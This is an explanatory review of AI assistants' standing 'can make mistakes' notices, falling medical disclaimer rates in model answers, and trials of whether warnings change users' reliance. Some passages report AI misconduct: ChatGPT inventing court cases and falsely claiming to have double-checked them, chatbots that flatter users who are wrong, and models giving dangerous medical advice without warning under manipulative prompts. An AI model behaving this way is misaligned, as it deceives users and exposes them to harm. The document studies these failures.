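# What Evidence Should Justify Removing Standing Error Warnings from AI Assistants

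## What the notices say and what they are for

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate replies. Many replies are right, but some are false and sound just as sure. Researchers call these hallucinations. The companies that run the assistants therefore keep a short line on the screen, usually near the box where the user types, warning that the assistant can make mistakes. This is a standing notice, a fixed message that stays the same whether the user asks for the capital of France or the safe dose of a drug.

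AI assistants have become far more capable since the first notices appeared, and a company may eventually want to remove its notice. Removing it too early could leave people acting on wrong answers they would otherwise have caught, while keeping it forever could mean maintaining a sentence that nobody reads. One possible replacement is a per-answer confidence signal, meaning a mark, number or phrase that shows how likely that answer is to be right.

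### Wording and position

By May 2023, ChatGPT displayed error warnings in two places. OpenAI's homepage for the chatbot listed nine points about its capabilities and limitations, one of which read "May occasionally generate incorrect information" (James Vincent, *OpenAI isn't doing enough to make ChatGPT's limitations clear*, The Verge, May 2023). A footer on every page of the interface read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Simon Willison, *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, 2023).

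The later wording is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It dropped the list of subjects and added an instruction. A commenter in the forum thread *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript* pointed out that it appears directly below the text box for every query. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives much the same advice at greater length and warns that the model may express high confidence in wrong answers.

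Toolnavs' third-party guide *Claude's three most common prompts* gives the notice on Anthropic's Claude as "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Anthropic's own help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, advises users not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to scrutinize high-stakes advice. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quotes its notice on these help pages, so the exact wording comes from people who copied it off the screen.

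Google's Gemini has a persistent footnote, which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." The 500 Yojanas blog post *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes* records a different version at the bottom of the screen, and the post's title is the full text of that notice. This apparently newer version omits the request to double-check. Google still makes that request in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, where it also advises against relying on Gemini for medical, legal or financial matters, but users have to find that page themselves.

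In the workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot, the notice sits below the box where the user types. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot drops AI can make mistakes alert by default* (2025) quotes it as "AI-generated content may be incorrect." The systems engineer Tobias Asböck reproduces Microsoft's own policy text in *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat*, where the wording is "AI results may be inaccurate." Neither version includes an instruction to check.

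Copilot also came closest to losing its standing notice. On 31 October Microsoft (2025) told the administrators who manage Copilot Chat for organizations that the notice would soon be off by default, and that they could switch it back on. The company explained that some users found the notice too distracting while others found it too subtle. On 3 November Microsoft (2025) revised the message to say that the notice would always be visible, and that administrators could make it bold and add a link to their own AI policy. On 1 December Microsoft (2025) revised the message again, changing only the timetable. The policy text still described the notice as hidden unless an administrator enabled it, but Asböck tested the setting and found the notice on screen several days later.

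The original plan rested on customer feedback, but Microsoft would not disclose how many testers had asked for the change, according to Windows Latest. Complaints that a line is distracting show that some people saw it, but Microsoft's messages contain nothing about whether those people checked more answers because of it.

### Two other texts that resemble the notice

The standing notice is different from the in-answer disclaimer, a caution that the model writes inside a reply, such as a statement that it is not a doctor, though discussions of AI warnings often conflate the two. In 2023, ChatGPT often began its replies with "As an AI language model..." Because the model generates these cautions along with the rest of the reply, they appear inconsistently. Willison often tried the same prompt several times and got a warning on only some of the attempts. When Vincent asked ChatGPT whether it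 could detect AI-generated text, it cautioned that its detection was not foolproof. Vincent then pasted in part of the article he was writing and repeated the question, and ChatGPT said without any caution that AI had generated the text.

A standing notice does not vary in this way, because the company's designers put it on the page and it appears regardless of what the model produces. Somebody has to decide to remove it, whereas in-answer disclaimers can fade as a company retrains its models, possibly without anyone choosing that outcome.

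The terms of use are a contract. In the terms for the consumer version of Copilot, effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) describes the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells users not to rely on it for important advice. The company gives no warranty of any kind, and users agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use. Using Copilot counts as agreeing, so a person can accept the terms without reading them. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reported that similar "entertainment" wording goes back to 2023 and that Microsoft confirmed it would change the language. A company could delete the on-screen notice without changing its terms, or do the reverse.

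### What the notice might be for

One job of a standing notice is to give people a more accurate idea of how often, and where, the assistant goes wrong. Both critics from 2023 thought the early wording did this badly. Vincent observed that the homepage warning would be more or less correct for Wikipedia, Google or the front page of *The New York Times*. Willison called the footer a "massive understatement" because it suggested occasional slips, when ChatGPT would also invent further details to support its first false claim. If informing is the purpose, a company would have to show before removing the notice that users, including new ones, have about as accurate a picture of the assistant's reliability without it as with it. A well-designed survey could provide much of that evidence.

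Another job of the notices is to prompt verification, which means checking an answer against another source, whether or not the check finds an error. Evidence about users' beliefs is not enough here, since a person can know that chatbots make mistakes and never look anything up. A relevant test would give comparable groups of users the same mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the notice, and record how often they check answers and how often they act on wrong ones, which is called overreliance. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Make clear how well a system can do what it can do*, uses the disclaimer in a chatbot called Hugging Chat as an example of something that has the potential to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them on a system's actual users. For instance, a notice could put people off correct answers as well as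 wrong ones.

The notice may also serve to limit the company's liability, and a company might want it for that purpose even if no one read it. The decision to remove it would then depend on evidence of how much weight courts and regulators give to a general warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) judge the legal protection to be limited.

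In some places the notice is also a matter of compliance. On 30 April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, without finding an infringement, after the companies made commitments about transparency. They added permanent disclaimers in Italian below their chat windows, warning of the risk of hallucinations. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) notes that the authority relied on consumer protection law in the DeepSeek and NOVA AI cases, and that the European Union's AI Act would not itself have obliged either company to warn users about hallucinations. Better models or favorable trial results would presumably not be enough for these companies to justify removing the notice in Italy, because they would also have to deal with their commitments.

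### From warning to action

A warning works only if a person notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it.

The notices are small and sit at the edge of the screen, so many users may never look at them. Those who do will see the same words on every visit and may become habituated, responding less as the warning is repeated without consequence. The phrase "can make mistakes" is plain English, but readers may take it to mean a wrong date or a misspelled name rather than a serious error such as an invented court case.

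Getting users to believe the notice is harder, because it competes with everything else on the page. Vincent argued that a sentence or two could not override the effect of a chatbot that writes in the "chipper tone of an all-knowing digital assistant." Blanchard and colleagues add that the organization posting the disclaimer usually also advertises the product, and that promoting a tool as reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked. Finally, to act on the notice, users need time and somewhere to check the answer. Someone who believes an answer might be wrong but has no quick way to check may use it anyway.

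The complaint that "nobody heeds the notice" is therefore ambiguous. If people do not see the notice, bolder type, which Microsoft now offers administrators, might help. If they see and believe it but cannot easily check the answer, bolder type will do little, and links to sources would probably help more. If they ignore it because they already know the information in it, nothing has gone wrong, and removing it should do little harm. These situations look the same in an experiment that records only people's final decisions.

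### Doubting, checking and relying

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies of AI advice often mix up. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response, and they distinguish attempting a check from detecting the error. Reliance is letting the response affect what one decides or does.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his local pharmacy is open on a public holiday, and it replies that the pharmacy closes at six. Chatbots have given him wrong opening hours before, and he suspects that this answer ignores the holiday. He tries to check the pharmacy's website, but it will not load and it is already twenty past five, so he relies on the answer and drives there. If his doubt came from the standing notice, the notice made him aware that the answer might be wrong but did not change what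 he did.

Something similar happened, with more at stake, to Steven Schwartz, a US lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to find precedents for a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The cases were fictitious. Schwartz later said he had been unaware that the chatbot's content could be false, although the footer was on every page he used. The transcripts show that he was suspicious enough to ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. The output included an apology and a claim to have double-checked, but as Willison pointed out, ChatGPT had no access to legal databases. Strictly speaking, this was not verification, because Schwartz consulted the same source twice.

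A person may also reject an answer out of general distrust without looking anything up, so a fall in reliance does not prove that anyone checked. Researchers have mostly not measured the earlier stages. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. When one of these studies finds that a warning had no effect on decisions, it usually does not show whether the warning failed to raise doubt or raised doubt that did not change what people decided.

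The reviewers also describe two ways doubt arises. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the user already knows. Or the user may know that a certain type of content, such as citations, numerical claims or medical guidance, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. A standing notice gives neither kind of clue because it is the same for every answer.

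### Three views on what should happen to it

Some people would keep the notice for as long as the errors persist. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, took a version of this position in an interview after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* reported him as saying that the company would go on advising users to double-check until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains." GPT-5 was giving wrong answers about 10 percent of the time. On this view the decision depends on the model's accuracy, and Turley's standard is high because a single weak domain would keep the advice in place for all the others.

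Others would drop the notice because they think nobody heeds it. The model's error rate then matters much less, since a notice that changes nothing protects no one even when errors are common. Supporters can cite Blanchard and colleagues, who found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They need to show that the notice affects neither inexperienced users nor regular ones.

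The remaining view is that signals attached to single answers should replace the notice. Willison proposed an early form of this in 2023. A request for legal precedents, for example, would trigger a message, visually distinct from the reply, warning that ChatGPT was very likely to invent realistic cases. Willison guessed that the system would need hundreds of such messages, plus another language model to decide when to show them. The programmer Max Woolf built a working prototype. In July 2023 Willison noticed that Claude had begun to do something similar. When he asked for a summary of a web page that did not exist, the made-up summary appeared below a warning that Claude could not visit links.

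These messages depend on the type of request, so they would be the same for a correct citation and an invented one. A full confidence signal has to differ between the two, which requires a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Google has offered a partial version in Gemini, which runs only if the user chooses to double-check a response by clicking a button. Google then searches the web and highlights statements in green where it finds similar content and in orange where it finds content that is likely to differ. The feature skips computer code and tables.

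## Medical disclaimers that disappeared from chatbot answers, 2022 to 2025

Companies have mostly kept their standing notices, but disclaimers within answers have become much rarer, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often these disclaimers appear in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025.

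### How the researchers counted

The team put 500 medical questions to 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The questions came from what people search for online, with 100 in each of five groups: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. The team also gave 1,500 images to 14 models that can interpret pictures, many of which were also among the 17. The images were equal numbers of mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Because replies vary, each model received every question or image three times.

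To find disclaimers, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice," and reviewed replies by hand. A disclaimer had to state explicitly that the model was not a licensed professional and that its reply was no substitute for professional advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The distinction makes sense because a referral gives people a next step without indicating how far to trust the reply. This narrow definition also makes the final numbers much lower than a broader one would.

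All testing took place between 27 February and 12 April 2025, so the years in the results are the models' release years. The figure for 2022, for example, describes how a 2022 model answered in 2025.

### How far the disclaimers fell

Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers to medical questions for 2022, 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to these averages and estimated a drop of about eight percentage points a year.

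The line fits well, but its four points are not directly comparable. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average covers nine models, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for more than six of the 7.5 percentage points, so most of the others must already have given almost no disclaimers. Comparing models from the same company is more informative, and disclaimer rates fell at every company.

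| Company | An early model | The 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |

The disclaimers had never been spread evenly across topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health, 13.7 percent of those about emergencies, and 0.3 percent of those about medication safety. Someone asking it whether two drugs were dangerous together would almost never have seen a disclaimer. So the later models removed a safeguard that had covered only part of medicine.

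For images, the reported average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent for 2023 to 1.05 percent for 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 11.7 percent of its mammogram answers in the May 2024 version, 1.7 percent in the August version and none in the November version, and all three versions had the same model name.

However, the 1.05 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for the four individual models, which have a simple average of about 10 percent. By 2025, three of the four companies had almost stopped adding disclaimers to image answers. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them for 3.1 percent of skin images and no other images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave them for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26 percent of skin images.

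### More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues also found that disclaimers tended to become less frequent as the models' accuracy in diagnosing the images rose. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and was weaker and not statistically significant for skin images and chest X-rays.

The correlation between higher accuracy and fewer disclaimers does not show that the warnings faded because people needed them less. It compares whole models, so it also does not show that a model leaves out the disclaimer when its answer is right and includes it when its answer is wrong. The same correlation would appear if newer models tend to be more accurate and also give fewer disclaimers for some unrelated reason, such as a change in the style that developers train for.

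The models gave disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included them for 52 percent of mammograms in the most suspicious category, compared with 34 percent of mammograms overall. The disclaimers became more common as the patient's condition looked more serious, which is not the same as the model being more likely to be wrong. A model can be wrong about a scan it reads as normal, and a patient who is falsely reassured may have the most to lose.

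### Why they disappeared

Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, because companies do not publish how their models' safety features work. They suggest that fluent conversation and user engagement may take priority in the models, so that disclaimers drop out unless developers deliberately keep them. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, suggested a commercial motive in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Without disclaimers, he said, people will worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more. No company has confirmed this motive in these accounts.

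In late 2025, OpenAI responded to a rumor that ChatGPT was no longer allowed to give medical advice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, the company said the model's behavior had not changed, and its head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice. In these comments, OpenAI did not explain why its models had stopped including that reminder in their answers.

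The law generally allowed companies to remove medical disclaimers from AI answers without showing that users would be as safe afterwards. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, reports the researchers' observation that no consistent, enforceable rule across jurisdictions required such disclaimers.

### Answers that send people to a doctor

Chatbots were still urging caution in 2025, despite that year's near-zero figure for disclaimers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted referrals as well as disclaimers and got almost the opposite result. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 real questions from patients about symptoms that no doctor had yet assessed. They graded each answer on a five-step scale, from no caution, through a general disclaimer and advice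 to see a doctor if symptoms got worse, up to advice to seek help urgently. In 97 percent of the 908 answers, the model advised consulting a professional, at least under some conditions.

Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89 percent of its answers directly advised the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The questions differed, and Reis and colleagues had selected cases in which a referral would often be sensible. Still, a model's answers can evidently drop the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" and continue to recommend seeing one.

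The referrals also became stronger as the cases became more urgent. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, all but four contained an explicit or urgent referral. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. For some models, its grades agreed only moderately with those of two doctors who graded a sample, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

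Older research makes it doubtful that disclaimers were ever routine. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave disclaimers in only about 11 to 13 percent of its answers to questions about hepatitis B. They also cite a 2023 study of chest pain cases in which ChatGPT often failed to mention its limitations.

Newer audits suggest that the split between referrals and disclaimers has persisted. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited 41 models from eight developers. It used 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the person concerned might describe it, and collected 35,055 answers. About 85 percent advised seeing a professional and about 11 percent carried a disclaimer. The 11 percent does not show that disclaimers have come back since 2025, because the audit counted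 any AI or medical disclaimer, a looser definition than that of Sharma and colleagues, and earlier models had also been relatively cautious about mental health.

### What the audits could not see

Sharma, Reis and Flathers and their colleagues all used the companies' programming interfaces, which let a researcher's software send a question and receive the answer as plain text, without the website's standing notice. A person who used GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT might have read an answer with no disclaimer in it while "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appeared just below. Sharma and colleagues therefore found a fall only in disclaimers within answers, which cannot show what happens when both kinds of warning are gone.

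The answers themselves may also differ between the programming interface and the ChatGPT website. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patient questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both and looked for sentences in which the model used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. GPT-5.4 included such sentences in 42 percent of answers through the programming interface and 24.7 percent on the website. For GPT-5.3, the shares were 10 and 6 percent. In ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for personal health questions, GPT-5.3 included them in 0.8 percent of answers.

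An audit through the API could therefore overstate how much caution ordinary users get. The gap between the two models also suggests that this caution can return as easily as it fades. However, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 with web search and extended reasoning and GPT-5.3 without them, so the settings may explain some of the gap.

None of these studies measured harm, so they don't show whether more people took the wrong dose or put off seeing a doctor after the disclaimers disappeared. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that this gap is built into the way people now get health advice. When a chatbot's guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, the user has nowhere to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A company that removed its standing notice under these conditions might see no rise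 in reported injuries even if injuries had risen.

### The caution under Google's AI Overviews

A company can keep a warning but make it very easy to miss, as Google did with the health caution on AI Overviews, the summaries it generates and places above ordinary search results. In February 2026 The Guardian reported, in an article that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that no caution appeared with the summary people saw first. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer version to find, in smaller, lighter type, an instruction to consult a professional for medical advice and the statement that "AI responses may include mistakes."

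Google did not deny this, but a spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews do not encourage people to seek professional advice, because the summaries often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate." In effect, Google was relying on these referrals instead of a disclaimer. The Guardian had also published examples of misleading health summaries in January. Search Engine Journal reported that Google responded to those examples by calling the vast majority of AI Overviews factual and helpful, and about as accurate as its other search features.

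Sonali Sharma, who led the study of disclaimers, told The Guardian that a summary at the top of the page can seem like a complete answer, so people feel reassured and never reach the caution. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the caution to be the first thing people see, in type as large as the rest. Both points are plausible, but The Guardian does not report how many users click "Show more" or whether those who reach the caution act differently. The dispute does show that a notice somewhere on a page is poor evidence that users have received a warning.

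### Should the disclaimers come back?

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer that companies cannot leave out. They also want the wording to depend on how serious the question is, how much harm could result and how likely the user is to misunderstand. For instance, an answer about a blocked nose might carry a brief reminder, while one about chest pain would carry a warning that the model cannot examine the patient and that waiting could be dangerous.

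The case against routine disclaimers is that they add nothing to a good answer. If a model correctly explains that a symptom needs attention and tells the user to see a doctor this week, adding that it is not a doctor gives the user little to act on. Some medical questions also seem to carry less risk than others. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, describes a 2026 study in which no model gave directly harmful advice on any of 25 patient questions about hemorrhoids. A disclaimer on every one of those answers would have discouraged people from following sound advice or led them to see the warning as meaningless.

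The evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had minimal effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. The trials in the next section address this question more directly. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer and also want it adapted to the seriousness of the question, but these demands conflict. A disclaimer in every medical answer will appear mostly in answers that are fine, however it is worded. Adapting it to the seriousness of the question is more useful, since it can help people judge when an answer is worth checking. But, like the messages Willison proposed, the adapted disclaimer would be the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

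Leaving the warning to the model also has a weakness, because models pressured into giving bad advice do not reliably warn the user. In a test described in the same review, models gave dangerous medical misinformation without a warning at a rate of 6.2 percent, which rose to as much as 37.5 percent under emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts.

### Accurate models, confused users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) suggests that missing disclaimers could matter even if a model's answers became good enough. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language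 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they liked.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than people who used other sources. Some users left out necessary details, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model.

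A company could therefore show that its model passes medical tests almost perfectly and still know little about how its users fare. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* similarly notes in its introduction that good results on licensing examinations do not guarantee safe advice on how urgently to seek care. Wrongly advising someone to wait can be fatal, while needlessly sending someone to hospital mainly uses up health services.

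The three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial also did not vary the warnings, so it provides no evidence that a standing notice would have helped. Many of the failures came from poor communication, and users cannot learn from a general warning about mistakes which symptom they forgot to mention.

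## Trials that tested the notice on users

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) directly tested a standing notice in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, using ChatGPT's own words, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short patient descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. They deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both conditions.

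After choosing a diagnosis, each student saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. The student could then switch or keep the original choice. Randomly selected students saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback, and the others did not. Students with the notice switched in 15.9 percent of cases, and students without it switched in 15.3 percent.

The paper's title says that the warnings "fail." The numbers support something more modest, which is that this trial did not detect an effect.

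### What the trial could have missed

Kiyak and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. The odds of switching are the chance that a student switches divided by the chance that the student stays, so a 15.3 percent chance corresponds to odds of about 0.18. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a value of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

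That range is very wide. Starting from a switching rate of 15.3 percent, an odds ratio of 0.46 would lower the rate to about 8 percent, and an odds ratio of 2.59 would raise it to about 32 percent. These conversions are approximate because the statistical model also adjusts for other differences in the data. The result is therefore consistent with the two-sentence notice having a large effect, either halving the number of students who took ChatGPT's advice or doubling it.

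The p-value of 0.84 means that if the notice had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 84 percent of such trials. It does not mean there is an 84 percent chance that the notice has no effect. A small trial can easily produce a high p-value even when a warning is useful, so this result does not show that the notice is ineffective.

A company that wants to remove its notice needs a stronger result, equivalence. Researchers test for it by deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collecting enough data to rule out a difference of that size. Kiyak and colleagues' interval would rule out only very large effects.

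### Students who rarely took the advice

Students without the notice kept their own diagnosis about 85 percent of the time in this trial, so even an excellent warning could have lowered the switching rate by at most about 15 percentage points. Kiyak and colleagues explain the result in the same way. They think ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already near a "behavioural floor," so one more caution could not lower it much further.

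They support this with a measure called weight of advice, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it fully. The students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of how people take advice. The comparison is a little loose because weight of advice suits numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way toward an adviser's figure. A student choosing between two diagnoses can only switch or not switch, so the 0.15 just restates the switching rate.

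Other doctors and medical students have been easier to sway. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases, and about 70 percent did. Physicians who got suggestions with planted errors scored lower than those who got error-free suggestions. These trials compared good advice with bad and did not test a notice, but a notice would have had more room to reduce errors among people like these.

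In the ambiguous cases, either diagnosis was defensible, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The trial therefore measured reliance but could not measure overreliance, which the notice is supposed to reduce.

The notice may still have made some students think. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of the group with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of the group without it. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the notice affected how students handled the advice but not which diagnosis they chose.

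### The same sentence after a misleading article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same ChatGPT notice on members of the public, using material that did change people's minds. Their first experiment had 603 American participants in six groups of about 100. Five groups read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The sixth read an unrelated article about a radio host. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory.

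People who read the misleading article agreed with the theory more than those who read about the radio host. Those who saw the ChatGPT notice after the misleading article agreed about as much as those who read it without the notice.

Besides reporting a high p-value, Spearing and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 5.78 times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had some effect, which researchers conventionally call moderate evidence of no effect. For people's general trust in AI-generated information, the figure was only 1.57, so the experiment could not settle whether the notice made readers slightly warier of AI in general.

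Before the article, another group read a much longer warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and state things that are false. This warning did lower their trust in AI, yet the article influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may not have known enough economics to find the article's flaws, even when they suspected it had some.

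The second experiment, with 620 people, supports that explanation. This time some readers saw a short correction after the article, stating that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and listing criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence. Readers who got both the correction and an expanded version of the warning about AI held views not significantly different from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. However, the correction alone did not do significantly better than the warning alone, so the experiment does not establish which works better.

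A company can attach a correction only to an error it has found. A standing notice covers errors nobody has found yet, but the reader has to work out what is wrong.

### A null result with a margin

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, with 2,610 people. The researchers decided in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each participant discussed a quarrel from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

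One group saw no warning, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But they barely changed how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

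Ibrahim and colleagues measured these effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. They set the smallest effect worth caring about at d = 0.15, enough to move the average person to about the 56th percentile of the group without a banner. They preregistered this threshold, filing it publicly before the study so they could not adjust it to suit the results. If the whole 95 percent interval lay below an improvement of 0.15, they would conclude that the banner had no meaningful benefit.

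An improvement is a negative number for the belief that one was in the right and a positive number for willingness to make amends.

| Banner | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warns of flattery | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warns of flattery and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

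The basic banner and the strongest banner pass this test for willingness to make amends, because their intervals stop at 0.14 and 0.09. These are informative null results, since any benefit was probably smaller than the researchers thought worth having. The interval for the basic banner's effect on the belief that one was in the right reaches exactly 0.15, at least after rounding. The other three intervals extend past 0.15, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. Even with more than 600 people per group on average, the experiment gave a clear result in only two of six cases.

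The contrast in the paper's title is also sharper than the results support. The strongest banner lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are almost the same size, so although the banners changed how people saw the chatbot, there is weaker evidence that they changed perceptions more than they changed influence.

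Flattery is also harder to check than factual error. Someone who doubts a date can look it up, but can't look up who was right in a quarrel with a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the question of whether warnings about hallucinations are similarly limited, but don't answer it. Their results are a reason not to use surveys of trust as the main evidence about a notice, because people can trust a chatbot less and still come away with much the same opinion of themselves.

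### When a disclaimer did help

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the best result for a disclaimer, which was one of three methods it tested for making people use a model's advice more carefully. The study gave 400 people recruited online two kinds of problem: a pair of hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and a task of estimating from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

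A quarter of the participants saw the advice alone. Another quarter saw advice that always ended with a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third group saw advice with the words the model had been less sure of highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the model's recommendation.

Bo and colleagues then looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). The LSAT results were as follows.

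| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

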